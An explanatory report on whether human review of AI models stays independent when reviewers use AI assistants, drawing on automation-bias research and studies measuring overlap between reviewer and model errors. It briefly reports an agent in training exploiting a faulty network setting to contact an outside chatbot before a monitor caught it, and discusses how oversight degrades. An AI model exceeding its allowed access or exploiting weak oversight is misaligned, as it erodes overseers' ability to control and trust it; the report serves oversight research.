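# Whether human-only review stays independent when reviewers rely on AI assistants

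## Human checkpoints in AI alignment work and what counts as unassisted

In AI development, human review means people checking the material a developer relies on to train, test and release a model. It is part of alignment work, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Reviewers compare a model's answers, read records of its behaviour in tests, and judge whether the results are good enough to release it. Developers want people to do this partly because they expect people to make different mistakes than models do.

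That expectation is harder to rely on when the reviewer also consults an AI. A reviewer may start from a suggested label, a summary of a long record, or a conversation with a model that has already processed the file. The *reviewed model* is the system whose output or behaviour the reviewer is checking. The *assistant* is the system the reviewer consults, and it may be the same model or a close relative. If the two share a weakness, the reviewer can repeat the assistant's mistakes without noticing. Assistance can also make reviewers faster and more accurate, so the practical question is how much of the separate check remains and what reviewers would give up to keep some of it.

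### Where people check a model

The earliest checkpoint is the preference label. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices, then trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. A mistake that many labellers share therefore becomes part of the main model's training target. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a potential feedback loop when developers train on users' approvals. A tired overseer approves whatever reads fluently, the developer counts the approval as success, and training then favours confident, skimmable output that is even easier to approve. The paper does not measure this effect.

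Models are tested after training, and a test transcript records what a model wrote and did during a trial, including the tools it used and often its written reasoning. Graders use the transcript to decide whether, for example, the model cheated or worked around a restriction. This work is slow, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that an AI agent's reasoning, plans, tool calls and exchanges with other modules accumulate faster than anyone can meaningfully read them, which is much of the reason reviewers seek help.

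Someone then has to review the evaluation results as a whole and check whether the test measured what it was supposed to, whether a failure was a fluke, and whether the safety conclusion follows. Developers increasingly write this up as a formal argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run should require structured safety documentation. The last step is sign-off, where particular people decide whether the model may go further.

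### OpenAI's review between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives a concrete version of that last checkpoint. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by staff) and external deployment (release to the public). A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

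*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a longer account in the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, describes the evidence at each step. Before staff can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests its alignment and whether monitors can detect its misbehaviour. Some of these tests replay work logs from Codex, the company's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to act. Before public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations, tests its most advanced models with an automated attack system, and reviews the alerts that monitors raised during staff use. Outside parties also test the most capable models.

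OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders that reviews whether safeguards reduce severe risks enough. The group can recommend deployment, more evaluation or stronger protections, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists sources for the company's risk assessments, including model evaluations, outside research, expert consultation, monitoring after release and incident investigations.

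So people are responsible for the review, but much of what reaches them has passed through automated systems first. In a small example from September 2026, an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, a monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the work stopped about two and a half hours after that. The monitor's alert prompted the human check. One of OpenAI's stated reasons for strict controls at this stage is that training involves huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. If the monitor had missed the episode, probably nobody would have opened the record that day.

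EconoTimes does not report whether the members of the release review read raw transcripts or AI-written digests.

### Why developers want a separate channel

Suppose one family of models suggests the preference labels, writes the tests, grades the transcripts and summarises the results, and that it tends to classify a certain kind of misleading answer as tactful. The labels will favour such answers, the tests won't check for them, the grader will pass them and the summary will omit them. Every stage will appear successful, but the agreement between stages adds no evidence of success because they all share the same bias.

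Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, examines the same problem in software security, where related models now write code, review it and attack it. He argues that a model tends to miss the kinds of flaws it tends to write, because they look normal to it. He attributes this to the systems' shared training data, model lineage, vendor and tools. The evidence he cites is fairly strong for pairs of models. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus collected 48 programs that coding agents had written to a single specification and found substantial shared failures, concentrated where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Nogueira and colleagues compared twelve models on 224 problems and found that a majority vote among five programs captured less than half of the reliability gain that independent errors would have allowed. Nobody has yet measured whether all three roles fail together, and Ghanem labels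 that claim a hypothesis. Applying it to alignment judgments requires a further inference, because no pass-or-fail test like those used for programs can determine whether an answer was manipulative.

Making the separate channel human doesn't guarantee independence, because people share textbooks and habits too. In a classic experiment that Ghanem discusses, Knight and Leveson had people write 27 programs independently, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. He concedes that models from other vendors, code analysers and formal proofs can supply independent checks for the faults they cover. But these checks can't settle whether the specification was right. Alignment work has a lot of questions like that, which seems to me a better reason for human review than the independence of people's errors.

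Ghanem also expects a person's errors to overlap less with a model's than another model's errors would, because people and models learn by different processes from different material. But he treats the overlap as something to measure for each pairing of reviewer and model, and he adds that a reviewer is independent of the model's verdict only if they form a view before reading it.

### Anchoring and automation bias

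Psychologists use the term *anchoring* for the pull of a first answer or number on a later judgment. A grader who would have given an answer 4 out of 10 may give it 6 after seeing that an AI gave it 8. Mitchell and colleagues write that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision when they see it before forming their own. This can happen even if the grader doesn't think the AI is especially reliable.

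*Automation bias* means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing what it failed to flag. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, describe people favouring automated recommendations over their own judgment even when better, contradictory information is available. They separate two kinds of error:

- An error of commission is acting on wrong advice without checking it against anything else. An AI summary states that the model asked permission before deleting files, the transcript shows that it didn't, and the reviewer passes the item anyway.
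- An error of omission is failing to act because the aid raised no alarm. The summary never mentions the deletion, so the reviewer never looks for it.

Omissions are the harder kind to find afterwards, because the file contains no piece of bad advice to point to.

Earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti summarise suggest that undue trust in a machine grows as its work gets harder to verify. Experience may reduce over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it, and a more accurate system can make it more likely, since people stop checking something that is nearly always right. These findings are a concern for current alignment work, which involves long transcripts and capable assistants.

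Reviewers can also rely too little on AI assistants. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that audit code, distinguishes misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (relying on it too little), which false alarms often cause. A reviewer who ignores a good assistant stays independent but makes avoidable mistakes. A developer may have to give up some independence to gain accuracy, or some accuracy to keep independence.

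### Degrees of assistance

*Unassisted review* is a judgment that the reviewer forms from the original material, with no AI output about the item available until they have recorded a verdict. *Assisted review* is a judgment formed with AI suggestions, summaries, explanations or analysis available. An AI opinion that arrives after the reviewer has recorded a verdict doesn't make that verdict assisted.

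Assistance comes in degrees. The table takes a reviewer who has to decide whether a model cheated in a test.

| Degree | What the reviewer works from | What the AI has already settled |
|---|---|---|
| None | The full transcript and the test instructions | Nothing |
| Search | The same, plus reference pages or a keyword search | Nothing about this item, if the search returns only originals |
| AI-selected evidence | Transcripts or passages that a model picked out | What is worth reading |
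| AI summary | A model's account of the transcript | What happened |
| AI verdict | A proposed label or score, often with reasons | The answer |
| Agent's analysis | A report from an agent that opened the files and ran its own checks | How to investigate, and the answer |

Using a search engine can make a review assisted, depending on what the reviewer enters and what comes back. A reviewer who looks up a technical term has learned nothing from an AI about the item under review. But if the reviewer pastes a passage of the transcript into the search box and gets back a generated explanation, the review has become assisted, perhaps without anyone intending it.

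When an AI selects the evidence, its influence is easy to overlook because the reviewer still reads original text. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, argues that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on their competence. Its experiment covered one task and one model and did not observe reviewers' decisions, so its evidence concerns only what reaches them. A reviewer who opens a transcript because an AI monitor flagged it already knows one of the AI's conclusions and does not see the transcripts it left unflagged. Drawing a random sample from all the transcripts avoids both problems.

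"Human-only" can describe nearly every row of that table, depending on who uses the term. "Human in the loop", as Mitchell and colleagues define it, covers giving feedback, validating output, making decisions and labelling data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes finer distinctions: a person *in* the loop approves each decision, a person *on* the loop monitors and steps in for exceptions, and a person *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. These terms specify when a person acts, but not what AI output the person had read by then.

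Research work can be accurately described as human-checked and still be AI-assisted. For part of *Beyond accuracy*, the author classified documents with AI assistance and then checked every entry. Similarly, a developer could call a release decision human-only because no AI had a vote, even if every participant had prepared from the same AI summary.

### Who employs the reviewer

Independence of judgment is easy to confuse with organisational independence, which concerns who pays, manages and can dismiss the reviewer. According to Ghanem, the engineering standard IEEE 1012 counts verification as independent only if it is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. He notes that two organisations can meet all three requirements and still share a model's blind spots if both license it.

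Whether a reviewer works unassisted is a separate question from whether the reviewer is free of pressure from the developer. A developer's employee who reads raw transcripts without AI forms an unassisted judgment, even if the employer applies pressure. An outside auditor who works from a summary by the developer's model is free of that pressure but may well repeat the model's errors.

OpenAI's outside assessors are a current example of the organisational kind. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as pilot assessors who examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Such rules help protect assessors from commercial pressure, but they don't determine whether an assessor reads original records or an AI's account of them. That depends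 heavily on access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman had said he would grant "employee level" access, and that the pilot appears much more restrictive. An assessor without access to the raw records has to rely on what the developer's staff or systems have prepared.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

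The best-known legal text on automation bias is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use in recruitment. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes this wording from paragraph 4(b), which names automation bias and singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. Overseers must also be able to interpret, override and disregard the output.

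*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* turns this into questions for companies, such as whether the interface offers several alternatives instead of a single prediction, and what information overseers receive to counter the bias. These are suggestions for showing compliance, and the paragraph does not prescribe a particular interface.

The obligations are not yet in force. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, rules for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, will apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in products under the sector laws of Annex I will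 apply from 2 August 2028.

Article 14(4)(b) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not require unassisted review. It concerns an overseer who can see the system's output and should know the risk of relying on it too much. The nearest requirement to a separate check is in Article 14(5), under which two people must separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. But the text doesn't bar either person from using AI. Article 14 also applies to the oversight of high-risk systems in use, so it doesn't cover how a developer's own staff label training data or review a model before release.

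## Measuring whether reviewers and models make the same mistakes

Suppose a model puts a flaw in 10% of its answers, and a reviewer misses 30% of the flaws in a test set. Multiplying the two suggests that 3% of answers will go out with an unnoticed flaw. The true figure will be higher if the reviewer tends to miss the kinds of flaw the model tends to make. To find out how much higher, a developer has to measure how much their errors overlap, both when the reviewer works alone and when an assistant is available.

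### How a flaw gets past both maker and checker

Ghanem describes the problem with two probabilities that differ from case to case. For a case x, b(x) is the chance that the maker introduces a flaw, and t(x) is the chance that the checker misses that flaw. Over all cases:

escape rate = (average of b × average of t) + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when b and t tend to be high on the same cases. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard. The maker errs on 2% of the easy cases and 18% of the hard ones, which averages 10%. The checker would miss 10% of flaws in easy cases and 50% in hard ones, which averages 30%. An unnoticed flaw then remains in 0.2% of easy cases and 9% of hard cases, or 4.6% overall. The product of the averages is 3%, and the covariance adds the other 1.6 points. It is positive here because the maker and checker find the same cases hard, even though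 they never communicate.

The idea comes from *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), which considers a large population of programmers writing to one specification. For each input, some share of their programs would fail. If an engineer picks two of the programs at random, the chance that both fail exceeds the product of their failure rates by the variance of that share across inputs. This variance is positive unless every input that occurs in use is equally hard. So programmers can work entirely separately and still produce programs that tend to fail on the same inputs.

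Eckhardt and Lee's result covers two programs from the same population. A person checking a model's work comes from a different population than the model, and the covariance between their errors could be negative if the person were strongest where the model is weakest. Ghanem credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that deliberately different methods can produce negative covariance. But the covariance is positive where the same difficulty makes both the person and the model more likely to err.

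The formula also assumes that, for any given case, the maker's error and the checker's error are independent. An assistant can break that assumption, because a reviewer who reads the model's wrong answer may adopt it on a case they would have judged correctly alone. The overlap in errors then comes from copying as well as from shared difficulty, and a single overlap figure can't separate the two.

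### Why separate people still fail together

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson studied programs written by 27 students from classes at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine in the 1980s. The students all worked from the same specification for a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the study. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

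Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. The reported statistics imply that independent failures would have produced about 126 tests on which two or more programs failed, roughly a tenth of the actual number.

Some of the shared faults were simple gaps in reasoning. The programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One affected program failed 231 times as a result and another 37 times, and whenever the second program failed, so did the first. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, which makes it hard to blame a particular course or teacher.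 They warned that their result came from one fairly small application and might not extend to others.

Programs written by AI also tend to fail on the same tests. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, reused the missile specification for their 48 agent-written programs and counted 429 tests that two or more programs failed, against about 115 expected under independence. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, so overlapping errors reduce the value of a second opinion but don't eliminate it.

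Human reviewers who have never seen an AI's answer will still share some errors with the model, because some transcripts are confusing and some labelling instructions are ambiguous. The effect of an assistant is therefore how much more assisted reviewers' errors overlap with the model's than unassisted reviewers' errors do on the same items.

### Four measures of overlap

The simplest measure is how often the reviewer and the model agree, but agreement mostly reflects accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, shows that two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of items even if their errors are independent. A developer who reports 90% agreement between staff and model has therefore shown very little about whether the staff are a separate check.

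Better measures use an answer key to sort the items into four groups: both right, both wrong, only the human right, and only the model right. The first three measures below use these groups, and the fourth needs a set of planted flaws.

| Measure | Calculation | Value if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Correction rate | Of the items the model gets wrong, the share the human gets right | The human's overall accuracy |
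| Joint-error ratio | Share of items both get wrong ÷ (human error rate × model error rate) | 1 |
| Phi | Correlation between the two sets of errors, counting each answer as right or wrong | 0 |
| Coincident-failure ratio | Checker's miss rate on the maker's own flaws ÷ miss rate on independently seeded flaws | 1 |

The *correction rate* is the easiest measure to interpret because it is the share of the model's mistakes that a reviewer would correct. But a careless reviewer also has a low correction rate, so the rate needs to appear alongside overall accuracy.

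The *joint-error ratio* adjusts for carelessness by dividing the reviewer's error rate on the items the model got wrong by the reviewer's error rate on all items. A ratio of 2 means that the reviewer is twice as likely to err on items the model got wrong as on items overall. The ratio's maximum depends on the error rates. For example, a reviewer who is wrong on 40% of all items can't exceed 2.5, even if they share all of the model's mistakes. Ratios from tasks of very different difficulty are therefore hard to compare. A ratio of 1 doesn't make a reviewer useful, because someone who labels yes-or-no items by tossing a coin also makes errors that are independent of the model's.

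*Phi* runs from −1 to 1. It is the covariance of the two error records divided by the square root of h(1 − h)m(1 − m), where h and m are the human and model error rates. The covariance is the share of items both get wrong minus the product of h and m. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that phi and several similar measures treat any two wrong answers as alike. If a human reviewer thinks the model under review cheated by reading the answer file, the reviewing model thinks it cheated by editing the test, and it did neither, phi counts a shared error. This can't happen with yes-or-no labels, because there is only one way to be wrong. For longer answers, Goel and colleagues propose a measure that also compares which wrong answers were given.

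Ghanem's *coincident-failure ratio* is a slightly different measure. It divides the share of the maker's own flaws that the checker misses by the share the checker would miss if someone else planted flaws evenly across all the cases. In the example with easy and hard cases, those shares are 46% and 30%, so the ratio is about 1.5.

The joint-error ratio compares the reviewer's performance on the model's mistakes with performance on all the items, including those the model got right. Ghanem's ratio compares performance on planted flaws with performance on the model's own flaws. It suits tasks where one party inspects what the other produces, while the joint-error ratio suits tasks where both answer the same question. Ghanem's ratio also depends heavily on the choice of planted flaws. If they are cruder than the model's own, the reviewer will catch more of them and the ratio will rise, even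 if the reviewer shares no blind spots with the model. Ghanem recommends calculating a separate ratio for each class of flaw, with confidence intervals, and measuring again whenever the model changes. His paper reports no measurements of the ratio.

### What happened when raters had an assistant

The most direct evidence on assisted review in AI safety comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), which collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items in eight datasets. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) had tested AI assistance for fact-checking, and the later study extended the approach to tasks closer to a safety reviewer's work. Raters judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether an agent's transcript looked suspicious, or whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe instruction.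 Other items covered factual questions, reasoning puzzles, cultural knowledge, fairness, and choosing the better of two replies.

Each item had three ratings without an assistant and three with each of two kinds of assistance:

- In the first, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. They appeared in random order and without the model's confidence, to discourage raters from simply taking the favourite.
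- In the second, Google's Gemini 3 Flash divided the item into smaller questions. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit, and left the others for the rater.

Shi and colleagues took the most common answer among the three raters as the human answer. They compared it with the answer Sonnet or Gemini gave when working alone.

Assistance seemed to make little difference to overall accuracy. The human answer was right on 62.5% of items without an assistant, 61.7% with Sonnet's candidate answers and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. Human accuracy rose on the items the model got right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini. But raters corrected fewer of the model's mistakes, which nearly offset that gain. The correction rate dropped from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini.

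Both methods of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 points on the 120 fairness questions, which come from legislation and medical sources and which unassisted raters found especially hard. But on factual questions that call for a web search, Sonnet's candidates lowered accuracy by 26.3 points, and much of that drop may be because the assistants had no search tool. On the robot tasks, unassisted raters judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans correctly, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% with assistance, while accuracy on safe plans rose. An average over all the robot tasks would hide the drop on unsafe plans, and missing a hazard is usually a more serious error than rejecting a safe plan.

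One item shows how raters can miss a correct answer after seeing a model's candidates. A user asks an AI which statement about eating disorders fits "my demographic trend", and the AI picks an option that presumes the user is male. The user then asks about their own gender, and the AI replies that it has no information about it. The answer key counts this as deceptive, and all three unassisted raters agreed. Of the three raters who saw Sonnet's candidates, two said it wasn't deceptive, although the correct answer was among the candidates. Across the deception items where Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

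A vote among three people could hide an assistant's effect on each of them, particularly if they all consult the same one. Shi and colleagues therefore also measured the accuracy of individual raters, weighting each dataset equally. On items the model got wrong, raters were 12.6 points less accurate with Sonnet's help (95% interval 9.3 to 15.8) and 10.8 points less accurate with Gemini's (8.0 to 13.7).

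### From correction rates to shared errors

The published percentages are enough to work out the overlap for Sonnet's candidate answers. Working alone, Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items. Unassisted raters corrected 36.7% of those errors and so shared the other 63.3%. That makes both wrong on 0.347 × 0.633, or about 22.0% of all items. With assistance, raters shared 79.4% of Sonnet's errors, and both were wrong on about 27.6% of items. For every 1,000 items, the four groups look like this:

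| Outcome | Unassisted | With Sonnet's candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 498 | 546 |
| Only the human right | 127 | 71 |
| Only the model right | 155 | 107 |
| Both wrong | 220 | 276 |

Without assistance, humans were wrong on 37.5% of items and the model on 34.7%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.347 × 0.375, or 13.0%, of items. Both were wrong on 22.0%, so the ratio of observed to expected joint errors is about 1.7. With assistance, the human error rate was 38.3%, which raises the expected joint error rate to 13.3%, and the ratio rises to about 2.1. The highest possible ratio at that error rate is 2.6. Phi, the correlation between human and model errors, rises from about 0.39 to 0.62.

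For Gemini's smaller questions, the same calculation gives a rise in the ratio from 1.7 to 2.2 and in phi from about 0.41 to 0.68. Human accuracy improved by two points in that condition, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen progress and missed that the raters' errors had become more like the model's.

Shi and colleagues report phi for unassisted raters but not for assisted ones, so the assisted figures here are calculated from their rounded results. They report a phi of 0.41 between unassisted raters and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. For raters using Sonnet's candidates, the calculated phi with Sonnet is 0.62, so their errors correlated with Sonnet's about as strongly as Gemini's did. The comparison is rough because the 0.60 comes from the 3,163 items in the test set and the 0.62 from all 3,957. The unassisted figure barely differs between the two sets,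 which suggests that the choice of items doesn't explain most of the difference between assisted and unassisted raters.

A second model may also become a weaker check over time. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar errors. In Shi and colleagues' data, unassisted people were less accurate overall than Gemini, yet they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unassisted raters would have been right on 78.0% of items, against 65.3% for Sonnet alone. With the assisted raters, the figure falls from 78.0% to about 72%. Both figures are upper limits, and the methods that Shi and colleagues tested for choosing between human and model answers did no better on average than simply using the more accurate of the two.

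### How far the result carries

Shi and colleagues' records don't establish that the comparison was randomised. They collected the three conditions in separate studies, and different people may have signed up for each. For the robot tasks, only 11 people supplied the unassisted ratings, compared with 21 and 43 for the assisted ones. Corrections fell sharply with both assistants, so I would be surprised if differences between raters explained the whole drop, but these data aren't enough to determine the exact effect of assistance.

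The raters were crowdworkers recruited through Prolific. A developer's own staff know more about how models fail and may be better at rejecting a bad suggestion. But they also review many more items, often from a model they have learned to trust, which may make them worse at it. We can't tell from the study which effect is larger.

Shi and colleagues deliberately chose items that were hard for models, keeping only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, because a model that is nearly always right leaves people little to correct. With Sonnet's candidates, human accuracy rose by 7.3 points where the model was right and fell by 16.1 where it was wrong, so the overall effect depends on how often the model is right. If those changes stayed the same for a model that is right 90% of the time, assistance would raise overall human accuracy by about five points, but reviewers would still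 correct far fewer of the model's mistakes than they would without assistance. That could be worthwhile for a developer who uses people mainly to label data accurately, but it's bad for one who uses them to find what the model missed.

Raters didn't necessarily see the model answer used to measure overlap, so assistance can contribute to errors that don't match the model's. On one factual question, Gemini's final answer was correct, but the smaller questions it gave to three raters led them to three different wrong film directors. On questions where the assistant lacked the comparison model's search tool, the measured overlap could understate how much raters followed bad advice.

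The second is the answer key, which Shi and colleagues required to be at least 90% accurate. When the key is wrong and both the human and the model are right, the calculation counts a shared error. Shi and colleagues found one such case when they read a transcript where raters appeared to have over-relied on the model's verdict of "suspicious". The agent had in fact leaked data, as the model described.

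Anyone repeating the measurement also has to keep the unassisted and assisted groups comparable. At one stage, Shi and colleagues had about seven unassisted answers per factual question but only three assisted ones. A vote among more people is usually more accurate, and this difference in group size alone reversed the apparent effect of assistance. On the cultural questions, their software at first discarded 25.8% of unassisted ratings because of how people had typed them, compared with 0.08% in the Gemini condition, where the form constrained the answers. The discarded ratings accounted for most of Gemini's apparent advantage on that dataset. Shi and colleagues corrected both problems before reporting their results.

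It is also unclear how much outside help the unassisted raters had. Only the robot tasks clearly prohibited it, and nobody recorded whether raters used the internet. If some consulted a chatbot, the real difference between assisted and unassisted review may be larger than reported.

### When reviewer and assistant hold the same evidence

A reviewer and an assistant can also make the same mistakes because they rely on the same evidence. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model this mathematically in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. In their model, a person and an AI each have a set of clues about a yes-or-no question, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the overlap is 0.5, half of the AI's clues are new to the person.

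People often treat an AI's evidence as independent of their own even when the two overlap, a mistake economists call *correlation neglect*. For example, one odd line in a transcript makes a reviewer suspect that a model cheated. The assistant points to the same line, and the reviewer becomes much more certain despite having no new evidence. In Kong and colleagues' model, correlation neglect can make a person less accurate with an AI's help than without it. A more capable AI can make the final decision worse if the person gives its evidence full weight and the overlap exceeds one half, because it supplies more evidence to count twice.

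Their data are more encouraging about assistance than Shi and colleagues' are. In ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with one of two older AI models, assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. People gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o, the stronger model, was more accurate alone than with a person, so its users would have done better to follow it more. Overlap in this experiment was fairly low, and Kong and colleagues could only weakly estimate how well people allowed for it. The harm from double counting is therefore still mostly a theoretical prediction.

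Shi and colleagues' results differ partly because of the questions people faced. Following an assistant helps when it is usually right and knows things the reviewer doesn't. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which models often fail, which is closer to the situation where a developer most needs a separate human judgment. Kong and colleagues suggest training assistants to supply what the person lacks, which could improve joint decisions even if the assistant became no more accurate. In their model, giving an AI more clues from the same pool doesn't reduce the expected overlap.

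## Judging after seeing the AI's answer

Seeing a proposed label or verdict first changes the reviewer's task. Someone who opens a transcript without AI help has to work out what the model did and whether that broke a rule. If the screen already shows "no violation", the reviewer can just check that answer and stop reading once it looks plausible. The reviewer can then easily miss a violation that appears near the end, or one that is only recognisable from two distant passages read together.

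Seeing an AI's answer before judging often helps. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) examined questions that people had answered while seeing an AI's two most likely answers. The suggestions helped when they made the right answer easy to check. On questions about long stories, for example, a suggested answer sent people back to a detail they had missed. But on tedious questions, a wrong suggestion let people skip work that a careful person would have done correctly alone. Suggestions can help or hurt when people review a long transcript, because the work is tedious and the transcript is full of details that a reader might miss.

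### Suggested labels and an unaided crowd

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how far suggested labels move a group's labelling towards a model's. Their main experiment used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccines and community support. Crowdworkers chose from 20 labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus", and could apply several or none. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

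One group worked without suggestions. Three others each saw GPT-4's labels in a different format: a plain list of "suggested tags", the same list marked as coming from AI, or labels already highlighted on the answer form. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the crowd also chose.

| Annotators who had to agree | No suggestions | With suggestions, across the three formats |
|---|---|---|
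| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Highlighting the labels in advance produced the most unanimous agreement, but even a plain list doubled the overlap at the usual threshold of three.

Schroeder and colleagues then graded the model against the crowd's labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of correct labels a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided crowd and 0.79 against the crowd that had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same both times. Llama 3.1, a second model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the crowd had seen its suggestions. A developer who builds a test set from labels made with a model's suggestions will overestimate that model, even with five people checking every item.

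The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. The unaided crowd found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while the crowd that saw GPT-4's plain list found 19.

The assisted labels weren't necessarily worse. The task is subjective, unaided annotators often disagreed with one another, and GPT-4's suggestions may have included things they missed. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident and did no worse on questions that checked their basic understanding. They weren't faster, though they may have spent some of the extra time on a question about the quality of the suggestions. But the overlap rose so much that agreement among assisted annotators, which researchers often treat as a sign of quality, could no longer show that five people had separately reached the same view.

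### What people do with wrong suggestions

Xu and colleagues had an answer key, so they could separate good suggestions from bad ones. They compared people with and without suggestions from GPT-5-mini on 122 questions where the model was least confident. The questions covered factual knowledge, reasoning, long texts and deceptive AI behaviour. On questions the model got right, seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions it got wrong, accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% interval −2.2 to 12.7 points). People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong.

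That result is milder than the sharp fall in corrections that Shi and colleagues reported. One reason may be that people working without suggestions rarely got these questions right when the model was wrong, so bad suggestions couldn't lower accuracy much. The comparison group was also allowed to use the internet and AI tools, provided they didn't rely on AI exclusively. The experiment therefore measures the effect of showing two answers to people who may already have consulted an AI, and it can't show how either group compares with unassisted reviewers.

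Some of the benefit was directly relevant to safety, because on six questions about deceptive behaviour the suggestions changed the majority answer from wrong to right. In all six, the AI was deceptive, and the suggestion led people to re-examine behaviour they would otherwise have dismissed as harmless. But Xu and colleagues also found signs that people fixed on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was correct.

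Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether the way a developer organises the work affects how well people catch bad suggestions. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures themselves, so they knew where every error was. Each person checked three tables in which the suggestions were either all right or all wrong, followed by seven tables that included four errors. The experiment randomly varied three conditions:

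- **Extra work for rejecting a suggestion.** Some people had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. They rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for people who only had to mark the error, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model.
- **Early experience.** Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start, rather than three right ones, made no meaningful difference to later performance.
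- **A bonus.** Offering £0.75 to the most accurate 10% had no meaningful effect either.

The extra work didn't make people less accurate overall, but it shifted their mistakes towards missed errors, which are more serious in a safety review. A form that asks for a written reason only when the reviewer disagrees with the AI creates a similar incentive to agree. Asking for a reason in both cases would remove that difference in effort.

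Participants' attitudes toward AI mattered more than any of these conditions. Among the 1,230 who completed an earlier survey, those with a more negative view of AI were more accurate and missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. This is a correlation, so making reviewers more suspicious wouldn't necessarily have the same effect.

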